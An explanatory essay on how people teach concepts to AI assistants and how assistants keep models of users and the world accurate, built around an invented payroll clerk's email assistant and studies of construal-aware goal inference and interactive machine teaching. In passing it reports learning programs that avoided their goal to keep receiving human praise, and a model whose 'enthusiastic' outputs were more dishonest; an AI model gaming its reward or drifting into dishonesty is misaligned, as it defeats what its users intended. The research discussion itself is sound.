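# Teaching concepts to AI systems through interaction, and keeping their models of users and the world accurate

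## What are taught concepts, user models and world states?

A taught concept is a category or distinction that a person conveys to an AI system so that the system sorts cases, and acts on them, the way that person would. A user model is everything a system holds about a particular user, whether written down or only implicit in the system's computations. A world state is the set of current facts about the environment the system acts in, such as which bookings are open or where an object is. Since at least the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people acquire categories, and user modelling is an established branch of human–computer interaction. Both subjects now apply to assistants built on language models, because the same program takes instruction in ordinary words, keeps notes on the user, and acts in the user's accounts.

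### An example: Ruth's inbox

Ruth, an invented user, runs the payroll at a hospital, works Monday to Thursday from seven to three, and wants her email assistant to put urgent messages at the top. She teaches it her own meaning of "urgent" because the dictionary meaning is little use to her when half the newsletters she gets have the word in the subject line. She labels three messages as urgent: the bank has rejected a payment file, the tax office wants a figure by noon, and a pension fund reports a missing transfer. She labels three others as able to wait: a colleague's thanks, a notice that a meeting has moved to next month, and the canteen menu. She then adds a sentence explaining that a message is urgent if leaving it until her next working day would cause somebody to lose money or miss a deadline.

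That category is the taught concept. People also convey their goals to AI systems through categories like this one, which is why they matter for alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The assistant also writes down Ruth's job and working hours, which become part of its user model. It keeps a list of unanswered messages, which is its record of the world state.

One way to distinguish taught concepts, user models and world states is to ask who or what could show the information to be wrong. Ruth decides what she means by "urgent", which is a taught concept. She is nearly always right about her working hours, which are part of the user model, but the hospital's roster could show that she is mistaken. Whether the bank has had a reply is a world state, and the mail server's records can show this even though Ruth may well misremember it.

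Sorting a single message can require a taught concept, a user model and a world state. Suppose a supplier writes at half past two on Thursday and needs an answer by noon on Friday. Under Ruth's definition the message is urgent, but only because her next working day is Monday. It would not be urgent for a colleague who uses the same definition but works on Fridays. And if Ruth has already answered from her phone, the message no longer belongs at the top for anybody. An assistant that understands the concept perfectly could still get this message wrong if it lacks a correct fact about Ruth or the inbox.

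*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction, separating facts about the user (identity, stable preferences, commitments) from facts about the environment, such as the state of a document or the availability of a resource. The two are sometimes hard to separate. Ruth's promise to send the bank a corrected file is a fact about Ruth, while whether the file has been sent is a fact about the world, and a careless note could easily confuse them.

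"World state" also sounds like "world model", a more common phrase with a different meaning. A world model predicts how things will change. In Ruth's case, the world state includes the fact that nobody has answered the bank's message, while a world model might predict that the bank will ring her if it hears nothing by noon. The "world" in "world model" can even be a person. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a model of how a user's condition changes in response to what the system does, and how that condition shows in the user's words.

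### Traits and user state

Some of a system's information about Ruth will stay true for years, and some will be false within hours. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) call a person's static properties "traits" and the specific context of an interaction "state". Ruth's preference for short replies is close to a trait. Her user state is her current circumstances, knowledge and aims. For example, she is in a hurry this morning, has not yet read the bank's second message, and wants an empty inbox before her holiday.

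Her job and working hours are circumstances that can change from one day to the next, though they feel like traits because they can stay the same for a decade. If a system stores them as traits, like her preference for short replies, nothing will prompt it to check them again.

Much of a user's state is also latent, meaning that nobody can observe it directly and the system has to infer it from partial evidence. Luo and colleagues give the example of a user who mentions having taken a new medication for two weeks. The user may be anxious about side effects, calmly tracking progress, or thinking of stopping, and the right reply differs in each case. Similarly, Ruth's "leave it till Monday" may mean that she judged the message harmless or that she is just tired.

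### Where a language model system can hold such information

Four technical terms come first.

- A language model, as Anthropic's *Glossary* describes it (Anthropic develops the Claude models), is a program with a great many adjustable numbers that has learned from vast amounts of text to predict the next word.
- An agent is an AI system that makes plans towards a goal and carries them out over several steps, for instance by creating files or using websites, with little or no human oversight; this is close to the definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).
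- An activation is a number that a neural network computes while it processes a particular input.
- An embedding is a list of numbers that stands for a word, a sentence or a document, in such a way that items with similar meanings usually get similar lists.

"Agent" is the loosest of the four terms. Hu and colleagues recall that in 2023 and 2024 some writers applied it to any language model prompted to use a calculator. Ruth's assistant is an agent in the fuller sense once it files and answers messages by itself.

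**Trained parameters.** Parameters are the adjustable numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. To put Ruth's concept there, a developer would fine-tune the model, which means training it further on her labelled messages. The model would then sort her mail without being reminded what she meant. Changing the concept later would be harder. Hu and colleagues point out that storing something new in the parameters takes retraining, which is expensive and tends to damage what the model had already stored. They therefore think parameters are better suited to broad knowledge of a field than to small facts about one person. Methods for rewriting single facts in the parameters exist, but Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, warn that a series of such edits readily alters things nobody meant to change.

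Inspection is no easier, because Ruth's working hours would not be stored in any one place in the model where she could read them. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, write that parametric memory "has no tombstone", the marker that a database leaves where it has deleted a record. Developers can partly get around this with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters attached to an unchanged model. Detaching the adapter undoes everything it taught, but its contents are as unreadable as the rest of the model.

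**Activations** change with every word the model processes, and this takes no computation beyond running the model. *MemOS* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes them as a transient state that the model generates as it works. They are usually gone when the session ends, although a system can save some of them and load them again later to avoid processing the same text twice. Activations can contain a user model that nobody wrote. If Ruth's phrasing leads the network to compute a pattern that corresponds to "senior, in a hurry", that pattern can shape the reply without being recorded in any note.

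People need special tools to examine this type of memory because they can't interpret the raw numbers. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) notes that this makes the memory hard to inspect, edit, or trace back to anything a user said. Hu and colleagues see some advantage in the unreadability, since it gives sensitive information some protection, but it also prevents Ruth from checking what the system has inferred about her.

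**The text of the current conversation** sits in the model's context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. Anthropic likens it to a working memory. At first, Ruth's six labels and her definition are held there, along with the developer's instructions, any documents she attaches and whatever the assistant's tools return. The larger windows hold up to a million tokens, the word fragments in which models process text, or about 3.5 million English characters at Anthropic's estimate of about 3.5 characters per token. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, so adding more text does not always help.

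Changing this information takes one typed sentence. The older sentence normally stays in the window above the newer one, though, and the model has to give precedence to the right one. Ruth can read her own side of the exchange, but many products do not show her the developer's instructions or the tool results. When the conversation ends, the window empties. Ding and colleagues add that text in the window is not labeled with who supplied it or on what authority, unless somebody adds a label.

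**Stores outside the model** range from a plain text file to a database. Assistant memory is information about a user that an assistant stores outside the model and brings back in later conversations. A note such as "works Monday to Thursday, seven to three" fits naturally there, and the list of unanswered messages also belongs in an outside store. Somebody with access can open, correct or delete the note in seconds. Han, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, judge that outside stores give the strongest support for recording where an item came from, who may use it and when somebody deleted it, and that memory inside the model gives the weakest.

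Many stores find notes by comparing embeddings, so an outdated note can still come back if it resembles the current request. Ding and colleagues also point out that deleting a note does not remove any summary the system has already made from it.

| Where | How Ruth's hours might sit there | What a change costs | How far a person can inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained parameters | As a slight shift across many numbers, after further training | A training run or a delicate edit, with a risk of side effects | Hardly at all by reading; mostly by testing the model's behaviour |
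| Activations | As a pattern that appears while the model processes her message | Nothing extra; they change with each new word | Only with special tools |
| Text of the conversation | As a sentence she typed this morning | One more sentence | Readable, except for the parts the product hides |
| Outside store | As a line in a file or database | A quick edit, plus a search for copies and summaries | Readable by anyone with access |

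Not all researchers use these four categories. Hu and colleagues group conversation text with outside stores, since both consist of separate, readable units, and Han and colleagues group activations with parameters. The four-way split is more useful for Ruth because what she could do about an error is different in each place.

The same fact can also be in several places at once. *MAPLE* (2026) gives the example of an invented user who prefers code examples to prose. A system might hold her preference as a line of text, as a fine-tuned adapter or as part of the session's internal state, and most systems in commercial use combine such forms. A note in an outside store affects a reply only after the system copies it into the conversation, where the model turns it into activations, and how the model then interprets "Monday to Thursday" depends on its parameters. (Zhang and colleagues report that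 researchers disagree on whether a document fetched in this way counts as external or contextual memory.) If Ruth edits the note halfway through a conversation, the old copy may still be in the context window, and the assistant may go on using it until the conversation ends.

### A wrong concept and an old record

Suppose Ruth had labelled her six messages without defining "urgent". All three urgent messages came from outside the hospital and the other three from inside, so the rule "urgent means the sender is from outside" fits her labels just as well as the concept she had in mind does. An assistant that learned this rule would seem to work for days. Then a nurse on one of the wards writes that her salary has not arrived and her rent is due tomorrow, and the assistant puts her message at the bottom of the pile. It had learned the wrong concept from the first morning, but the error only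 showed when an urgent message came from inside the hospital.

Now suppose that the assistant did learn what she meant, and that in March Ruth leaves the hospital for a university admissions office, where she works Tuesday to Friday. She keeps the assistant. On her first Friday afternoon, a message arrives with a deadline of noon on Monday. According to the assistant's stored note, she still starts work at seven on Monday morning, five hours before the deadline, so the assistant files the message as one that can wait. She will not see it until Tuesday. The old note also causes false alarms. The assistant puts a Thursday message with a Friday deadline at the top, though she will be in on Friday and could deal with it then. The assistant has the right concept, but its record of her schedule, which was true when the assistant made it, is now out of date. This is a separate problem, because Ruth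 had no particular reason to tell her email program about the change.

Records of the world go out of date in the same way, but faster. Ruth's job changes once in several years, while the list of unanswered messages goes out of date every time she sends a reply from her phone.

To Ruth, the nurse's message and the Friday message look like the same mistake, because both were urgent and ended up at the bottom. One way to tell them apart is to run the assistant on her old mail. The outsider rule would have misfiled messages from her first week at the hospital, but the outdated hours would not have, because they were correct then.

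She will most likely skip the test and mark the Friday message "urgent". That is a natural way to correct a badly learned concept, but it works poorly when the problem is an outdated record. The assistant now has a seventh example that conflicts with everything it has stored, and it may resolve the conflict by broadening the concept to cover, say, all messages from the admissions office or any deadline within three days. The recorded working hours would still be wrong, and the concept, which had been right, would now be wrong too.

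The new job could also change what Ruth means by "urgent". In admissions she may come to treat a distressed applicant as urgent even when no money or deadline is at stake, in which case the concept was once right but is now out of date. Her click on "urgent" looks the same whichever of these has happened, so the assistant would need other evidence or would have to ask her.

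## Why might an AI system need a person's concepts before it can serve that person's goals?

Ruth's click on "urgent" was hard to interpret because the assistant could see what she did but not how she understood the situation. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) that this is a general difficulty in working out what people want. What a person values depends on the concepts she uses to understand her situation, so a system that mistakes her concepts is liable to mistake her goals too. They therefore treat "concept alignment", getting a system to represent a situation as the person does, as a precondition for "value alignment", getting it to pursue what she values.

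*Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of young children, who think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching somebody pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult who both want to share the juice fairly may still disagree about who gets which glass. An adult who forgets how the child sees the glasses could easily think the child is greedy.

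### Inferring goals from behaviour

The usual formal method for this kind of inference is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives a reward, a score for how good each outcome is, and learns to act in ways that maximise its total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from behaviour and looks for the rewards that would explain it. The observer calculates how somebody would act under each candidate set of rewards and favours the candidates that best fit what the person did. The inferred rewards can also help predict behaviour in new situations. For example, an observer who has inferred from meals at home that somebody dislikes spinach can predict what she will avoid in a restaurant.

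Nearly all such methods assume that people plan well, apart from random slips, and that they plan with a correct understanding of how the world works. Rane and colleagues drop the second assumption. People have limited attention, so they plan with a simplified version of the problem, which the researchers call a "construal". For example, someone may stand in a bicycle lane because she has not noticed it is one. An observer who assumes she has noticed can explain her behaviour only by supposing that she wants a bicycle to hit her.

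In the formal version, R stands for the person's rewards. T stands for the real workings of the situation, meaning the probability of each outcome after each action. The standard observer assumes that the person plans with T, and calculates how probable each R is given her path:

P(R | path) = P(path | R, T) × P(R) / P(path)

The person may really be planning with a simpler picture, T′. The joint observer has to infer her rewards and her picture together:

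P(R, T′ | path) = P(path | R, T′) × P(R, T′) / P(path)

The first term on the right is the probability that someone with those goals and that picture would take the path. P(R, T′) is how plausible the combination was before the path was observed, and P(path) scales the results so they add up to one.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on the difference in performance, on the real task, between an observer who models the construal and one who does not:

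difference ≤ γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

Here γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of each later step relative to the one before it, Rmax is the largest possible reward, and d measures the worst mismatch between T and T′. The limit rises steeply as the person plans further ahead, from 90 times Rmax times d at γ = 0.9 to 9,900 times Rmax times d at γ = 0.99. But this only shows that the difference could be large. If someone believes an open door is locked, d has its maximum value of 2, so at γ = 0.9 the limit is 180 times Rmax, although no two plans can differ by more than 20 times Rmax. The formula therefore gives no useful limit for such mistakes, and the argument rests on examples and simulations.

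### Alice and the bakery

The paper's main example is Alice, who wants a cup of coffee. A small bakery has delicious coffee and her favourite pastry, while a fast-food outlet has a queue, high prices and decent coffee. She would always choose the bakery if she thought she could get there, but it is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know she can get in that way, so she goes to the fast-food outlet.

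An example with invented numbers shows how the two formulas give different results. Suppose Alice takes the route that fits her goals and her beliefs about the city 95% of the time, and an observer watches her on three days. On two days, the bakery is in its courtyard and she buys fast food. On the third, she is in a district where the bakery opens onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. If all four combinations of preference and knowledge are initially equally plausible, the observer can compare them by multiplying the probabilities across each row.

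| Alice prefers | Knows the building is unlocked? | Fast food, day 1 | Fast food, day 2 | Bakery, day 3 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.002 |
| Bakery | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.857 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Fast food | No | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.045 |

The standard observer uses only the rows in which Alice knows about the building and infers with 95% confidence that she prefers fast food. The joint observer uses all four rows and gives a probability of about 90% that she prefers the bakery.

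Without the trip on day 3, the joint observer would put the chance that she prefers the bakery at only about one in three, because someone who loves fast food would have behaved the same way. Allowing for a person's construal guards against false confidence, but the observer still needs to see behaviour that distinguishes the possibilities.

Rane and colleagues ran a version of this in three small mazes. Simulated walkers headed for a pink or a yellow goal around blue blocks, some of which had a light-blue "notch" that a walker could pass through. Some walkers did not understand notches and treated every block as solid. When a walker understood notches, the standard and joint observers did about equally well. A walker who preferred pink but did not understand notches reached the pink goal in only one of the three mazes. The standard observer confidently inferred that she preferred yellow,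 while the joint observer correctly inferred that she preferred pink.

The program had help, though, because the researchers had built in the one distinction that mattered, and it only had to decide whether the walker was using it. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded model like theirs would not be enough. The setup also treats two kinds of ignorance alike. A walker who ignores the difference between light and dark squares lacks a category, whereas Alice knows what an unlocked building is but lacks a fact about this one. Both lead to the same wrong inference about goals, but Alice only needs to be told the fact, while the walker may need to be taught the category.

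### The experiment with human participants

The researchers then gave 100 people the same puzzle. Each participant watched replays of the four types of walker, who now had names such as Janet and Andrea, and answered true-or-false questions about whether each walker realised she could walk through notches and whether she preferred the pink goal.

When the walker understood notches, 99% of participants correctly identified a preference for pink and 98% a preference for yellow. When she missed the notches and preferred yellow, 98% were correct. In the hard case, where she missed the notches and preferred pink, 70% were correct. That is well above chance, but the other 30% gave the standard observer's wrong answer.

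Participants' judgements about preferences correlated more strongly with the joint observer's (0.970) than with the standard observer's (0.757), but each figure is based on only four scenarios, so the comparison is fragile. The instructions also told participants that people might not be paying attention to the notches, and that a goal might then seem inaccessible to them. The experiment therefore shows that most people can allow for somebody else's construal once they have been told it may differ, but not that they do so unprompted.

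Alice's picture of the city was a simplified version of a real one. The essay *The Pointers Problem* considers a harder case, in which a person values something that may exist only in her picture of the world, such as the happiness of ghosts. If a system adopts her picture, it will predict the world badly, but if it keeps its own, "ghosts" will not refer to anything in that picture. Joint inference might reveal that she cares about ghosts, but it would not show what to do for her.

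### Thought partners

Collins, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Building Machines that Learn and Think with People*, want to build whole assistants on the principle behind the joint observer. They call such an assistant a "thought partner", meaning that it and the user can understand each other and share enough of a picture of the world to work together. They propose giving it explicit, structured models of the task, the world and the person, with separate parts for things like the user's goals, beliefs and limited attention. They contrast this with leaving a network to learn these things from data.

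One example is WatChat, a system that answers a programmer's questions about why a program behaved surprisingly. It represents each possible misunderstanding as a small buggy program, works out which bug would have led the programmer to expect different behavior, and explains that misunderstanding. Another is CLIPS, which follows instructions from a human partner. If a cook asks it to "prepare the vegetables while I knead the dough", CLIPS infers that they are making pizza and chooses the vegetables accordingly. It uses a language model to estimate how likely the cook would be to say those words under each possible intention, and a separate program to plan the actions. So the proposal allows language models but doesn't rely on them for everything.

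Collins and colleagues doubted, for several reasons, that larger models and more human feedback would be enough. They argue that such training produces systems that imitate what people say without robustly simulating how people think, for instance about other minds. They cite 2023 work by Tomer Ullman, in which trivial changes to a test about other people's beliefs made language models fail, and evaluations in which models trained with extensive human feedback still had trouble planning towards unfamiliar goals. They also think that abilities that emerge by accident in systems trained for something else may be brittle. Their final reason is that people can inspect and edit a structured model piece by piece.

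The evidence about what AI models fail at comes from 2023 and 2024, so it is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The point about inspection does not depend on how capable the AI models are. Explicit models of a person also have dangers. According to the article, an inaccurate one can lead an assistant to pursue the wrong goals, and someone could use an accurate one to manipulate the person.

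### What language models have already learned from text

The observer in the maze had only the information about people that the researchers programmed into it. A language model is trained on millions of accounts of people who missed a turning, misread a label or didn't know that a door was open. It may therefore have most human concepts, and a good sense of how people make mistakes, before it interacts with a particular user.

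*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a sufficiently powerful learner exposed to language will recover many of the conceptual and causal structures that support human thought. Experimental results are consistent with this. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reports that, after seeing a few examples, models could reliably identify the word a description defined. In four experiments, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that language models matched the way people learn logical rules more closely than symbolic models with built-in logic did. This is a difficulty for Collins and colleagues, because one would expect explicit structure to help most with logical rules.

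The essay *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* extends the point to values. It argues that GPT-4, a model from 2023, could already tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person and generally did what users meant. The essay treats whether a system cares about those outcomes as a separate question. If it is right, a model could have all the concepts it needs and still fail to serve a person's goals.

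How closely models' concepts match people's depends on how researchers ask. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, for four properties or associations for each of 293 abstract nouns. They counted how often each word drew answers about the senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, or mere verbal association. The best model's pattern correlated with the human pattern at about 0.38, and they estimate that the patterns of two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer emotions than people did, and larger models did no better.

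When the same researchers asked the models to rate nouns on named dimensions, such as emotion or morality, the best correlation rose to 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and larger models did come closer. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) compared ratings from five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, with those of 20 people and with brain recordings of a storyteller and 22 listeners. Larger models were again closer to people, and the biggest remaining differences concerned emotion, social life and whether something is alive. Some of these gaps may be fairly easy to narrow. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes work by Wu and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a sample of human ratings substantially improved a model's judgements about the senses and movement.

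So the models seem to have much of the relevant knowledge but do not always use it as a person would unless asked to. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. A model could produce bookish associations for "urgent" and still sort Ruth's inbox correctly.

*Uncovering Gaps in How Humans and LLMs Interpret Subjective Language* (Jones, Patrawala and Steinhardt, 2025) provides more direct evidence that a model that has learned a word can still act on it strangely. Jones and colleagues estimated how subjective words in a prompt changed a model's output, then looked for effects that human annotators would not expect. When they asked Llama 3 8B for an "enthusiastic" text, the result was more dishonest than the response to a plain request 97% of the time. Edits meant to make a text "humorous" made it more demeaning every time. These are the study's most striking cases, and both models tested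 were small and are now old, so the rates probably don't carry over to current systems, though the kind of error might.

Asking a model for a definition would not necessarily reveal such an error. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a short test will reveal the mistake. A model's misunderstandings may not follow those patterns. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that had learned to label pictures "wolf" when they had snow in the background, much as Ruth's assistant might have learned that urgent messages come from outside the hospital.

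### Private meanings

An AI system that knew exactly how people commonly use a word would still not know what a particular user means by it, because people's concepts differ more than they realise. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues asked 1,799 Americans questions about animals and politicians, such as whether a whale or a penguin is more similar to a finch. Participants who were asked the same question twice repeated their answer 88% of the time, but two participants picked at random agreed only half the time. The researchers estimate that common nouns have at least ten to thirty measurably different meanings among the public. Participants typically expected about two thirds of other people to agree with them, even on questions where hardly anyone did.

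Few conversations depend on whether a whale is like a finch, and *Avoiding Conflict* argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing on their concepts. Disagreement starts to matter when someone has to act on a borderline case on someone else's behalf, as Ruth's assistant does all day.

Language models may be bad at guessing an unusual meaning. In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024) used models to simulate populations of speakers, and none of the models matched human diversity. Models further trained on human or AI preferences generally showed even less diversity than those with instruction training alone. A user's own writing can help a model learn what that user means. *Centroid analysis* describes a study by Johns of 500 Reddit users, in which word meanings varied between users, and between topics for the same user. An assistant that had read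 Ruth's old mail might therefore pick up some of her usage, but it would not find her rule about money and deadlines if she had never written it down.

### What survives of each position

Rane and colleagues are right that an observer can get a person's goals badly wrong by ignoring her concepts. But "prerequisite" is too strong if it means that the concepts must come first, because in their own formula the observer infers concepts and goals together. Alice's trip to the street-side bakery was evidence about both. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, defines value alignment as an ongoing process between people and machines, which fits the formula better than a fixed order.

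The word "alignment" can also mislead here, because it may suggest that an AI should see the world as the person does. The observer that succeeded kept the correct map of the maze and a separate estimate of the walker's map. An assistant that had only Alice's picture of the city could never tell her that the building was open.

Rane and colleagues left unsolved where the candidate concepts would come from, and language models remove much of that difficulty. A language model can list a dozen things that Ruth might mean by "urgent", including the right one. It still needs her labels, her explanation or her answer to a question to identify which one she means.

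Collins and colleagues' doubt that learned models can reason in human-like ways looks weaker than it did in 2024. Combining a language model with an explicit record of the user, as CLIPS does, is still attractive because the user can read and correct the record. If the assistant writes down "urgent: someone loses money or misses a deadline before Ruth is next at work", Ruth can correct that sentence, which she could not do with a pattern of activations. Whether explicit models also lead to better guesses about users is a separate question, which Collins and colleagues address with case studies rather than a direct comparison. *From Found to Designed* (2026) similarly argues that the concept-like features researchers find inside trained models fall far short of human concepts, and that developers should therefore build in conceptual structure from the start. It is a design proposal and does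 not make the direct comparison either.

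## How can people teach a concept with examples, features and corrections?

Ruth can teach an assistant what she means by "urgent" by labelling some examples, looking at how it sorts the rest, and labelling some more. This is the oldest method, and researchers call it interactive concept learning. It suits categories that people can recognise more easily than describe, because nobody has to put the concept into words.

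Most of the experiments below date from 2009 to 2023 and used learning programs far weaker than current AI models. Their accuracy figures are mostly out of date, but their findings about people as teachers are probably less dated.

### Which examples to show the person

CueFlik was a research system for searching images on the web. A search for "stereo" returns many kinds of pictures, so a user who only wants product photos marks a few images that qualify and a few that don't. CueFlik finds which measurable properties, such as colour, edges and texture, best separate the two groups. It then ranks the remaining images by how close each is to her positive examples compared with her negative ones, and shows her some of the results so she can decide what to label next. She can later reuse the "product photo" concept in a search for cars.

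Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues (2011) report in *Effective End-User Interaction with Machine Learning* that people trained better image concepts, in less time and with fewer examples, when they saw only the best and worst matches between rounds of labeling instead of the whole ranked list. The full list may have drawn their attention to doubtful images in the middle, so that they kept adding labels to fix small inconsistencies. Showing people the images that the program was least sure about made no significant difference, although labels for those images should in theory be the most informative.

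The best matches look very like images the person has already labelled, so labelling them adds little. In *Overview-Based Example Selection in End-User Interactive Concept Learning*, Amershi, Fogarty and colleagues therefore tried "overviews", small sets of images chosen to cover the variety among the current matches and non-matches. Twenty volunteers each trained ten concepts, spending up to four minutes on each. A concept's score was the average rank it gave to ten target images, so lower is better.

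| | Overviews | Best and worst matches |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached | 128 | 149 |
| Time taken to reach it | 108 seconds | 120 seconds |
| Final score | 178 | 223 |
| Total time | 197 seconds | 176 seconds |

Overviews led to better concepts, and the difference in how long the groups took to reach their best score could have been due to chance. But both groups kept labelling after reaching that score, and their concepts got worse. One volunteer complained that "as I kept going it did worse".

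In a later study, people could undo labels and return to earlier versions in some tasks. They did so in 68% of those tasks, and ended up with better concepts in the same amount of time. When people saw a graph of the program's estimated reliability, they spent longer on the task without getting better results, apparently because they were trying to make the line go up instead of looking at the pictures.

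### Two examples, ten questions or a thousand random cases

How many examples a concept needs depends heavily on who chooses them. The standard example is a threshold on a single scale. Suppose Ruth treats a payroll error as urgent if it is at least £340, errors are spread evenly between £0 and £1,000, and the assistant has to find her cut-off to within £1, or one part in a thousand. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of finding such a threshold.

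With random examples, the assistant waits for errors to arrive and sees how Ruth labels them. It learns only that the cut-off lies between the largest error she left and the smallest she called urgent. After n errors, neighbouring amounts are about £1,000/n apart on average, so it needs on the order of 1,000 labels to locate the cut-off to within about £1.

In active learning, the learner chooses which examples to ask about. The assistant asks Ruth about £500, which she says would be urgent, then £250, which could wait, and then £375, which would be urgent. Each answer halves the range that could contain her threshold, so ten questions narrow it from £1,000 to £1,000/2¹⁰, or about 98p.

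A teacher who knows where a concept's boundary lies can choose examples just on either side of it. Ruth knows her cut-off for urgent errors, so she shows the assistant an error of £339.50 that can wait and one of £340.50 that is urgent. Any cut-off that fits both examples is within £1 of hers.

The gap widens as the allowed error shrinks. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) gives the general rule that, for an error of ε, the number of random examples needed grows in proportion to 1/ε, while the number of questions grows with the logarithm of 1/ε. To find the cut-off to within 10p, the assistant would need about ten times as many random labels, or three or four more questions, while Ruth would still need only two examples.

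She could just type "£340", but teaching by example is for cases where the person can't write the rule down in a form the system can use. Zhu and colleagues mention a geologist who can sort rocks correctly and choose good samples for students, but can't directly transfer the boundary in her head to theirs.

The ideal teacher also has to know how the learner learns. Suppose a teacher wants to show that one quantity is always twice another, and gives the example "1 gives 2". A learner that fits a line through the origin in the ordinary way will find the correct multiple. But many programs pull their estimates towards zero to avoid relying too heavily on a few examples. If the strength of that pull is 0.5, the learner's estimate will be 2/1.5, or about 1.33. To correct this, the teacher would have to give a false example, "1 gives 3". Few people would think of doing that, and Ruth doesn't know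 how her assistant learns.

### Why people don't teach like the ideal teacher

Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, in *How Do Humans Teach*, asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. The participants laid out photographs along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labelled each one. Then they held up cards for the robot, using as few as they thought necessary. The ideal teacher would have started with the two objects on either side of the boundary, but nobody did. Twenty people started with the most graspable object, six with the least graspable, and five with something else. They used about eight cards on average. (The robot wasn't really learning, so nobody got any feedback that might have changed their approach.)

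Most of those asked said they had wanted to start with clear examples. Khan and colleagues show that this can be sensible, because real objects differ in many ways at once. If the robot sees a graspable object and an ungraspable one that are close together on the ruler, it may learn to tell them apart by some other difference, such as colour.

Their model has a learner that considers rules about one feature at a time and picks at random among the rules that fit both examples. Its expected error after one positive and one negative example is

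error = ((½ − b)² + (a − ½)² + c) / (2(a − b + c))

Here a and b are the positions of the positive and negative examples on a scale from 0 to 1, the true boundary is at ½, and c is the total difference between the two examples on features that don't matter. If c is 1, a learner given two examples right at the boundary is wrong half the time, which is no better than guessing, because nearly every rule that fits is about an irrelevant feature. With examples from opposite ends of the scale, it is wrong 37.5% of the time. If c is 0, the learner is almost never wrong with examples at the boundary, and is wrong 25% of the time with examples from opposite ends. So the ideal teacher's two examples, which sit at the boundary, only work if they differ only in the feature she is teaching.

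Ruth's six messages had exactly this problem, which is why the outsider rule fitted them so well.

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) gave people instructions for choosing examples. Participants taught a program to recognise a type of cartoon face, such as an angry one, defined by a few features out of eight or sixteen. The teacher first showed an angry face, then another angry face with every irrelevant feature changed, and then, for each essential feature, a face with only that feature wrong. If two features out of sixteen matter, four examples are enough to pick out the right rule from about 43 million. There are that many possible rules because each one can require either version of a feature or ignore it.

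Without the recipe, 17 of 80 people gave examples that identified the concept, and only one of them used the minimum number of examples. With the recipe, 41 of 80 succeeded, 17 of them with the minimum number, but about half still failed. Some people forgot which features they had already changed, and others made mistakes without noticing.

The second step would have helped Ruth. If she had labelled an urgent message from inside the hospital, on a different subject from the others, she would have eliminated the outsider rule before the nurse wrote.

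Ten questions are enough for a system to learn a threshold, but letting the system ask all the questions can make teaching harder for people. *Power to the People*, a review by Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues (2014), describes a study in which a robot did this. People found the constant questions annoying, and some lost track of what they were teaching. When people taught by giving rewards, they gave more praise than criticism, contrary to the designers' assumptions. This led some programs to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the praise.

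### Teaching the parts of a concept

The same review describes a study in which people tried to correct a program that sorted email. They worked on paper mock-ups, could write whatever they liked, and offered many kinds of advice besides labels. Simard, Amershi and colleagues want to build systems that can use this kind of advice (*Machine Teaching*, 2017). In their approach, the person chooses which examples to look at, labels them, supplies features, and breaks the concept into simpler ones. *Interactive machine teaching*, by Ramos, Meek and colleagues, develops the idea as a repeated exchange between a teacher and a learning system. Microsoft's *Platform for Interactive Concept Learning (PICL)* (2015) was a tool of this sort for people with no expertise in machine learning.

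A feature is a property that the system can measure and use, such as whether a page contains the word "recipe". Labels can't make up for a missing feature. Suppose Ruth gets the message "Please confirm by noon tomorrow" twice, on a Tuesday and on a Thursday, both times at half past two. She labels the first "not urgent" because she'll be at work at seven the next morning, with five hours left to reply. She labels the second "urgent" because she won't be back until Monday. If the assistant only looks at the words of a message, these labels contradict each other, and more labels of the same kind will add to the confusion. Adding the feature "time until Ruth is next at work" removes the contradiction.

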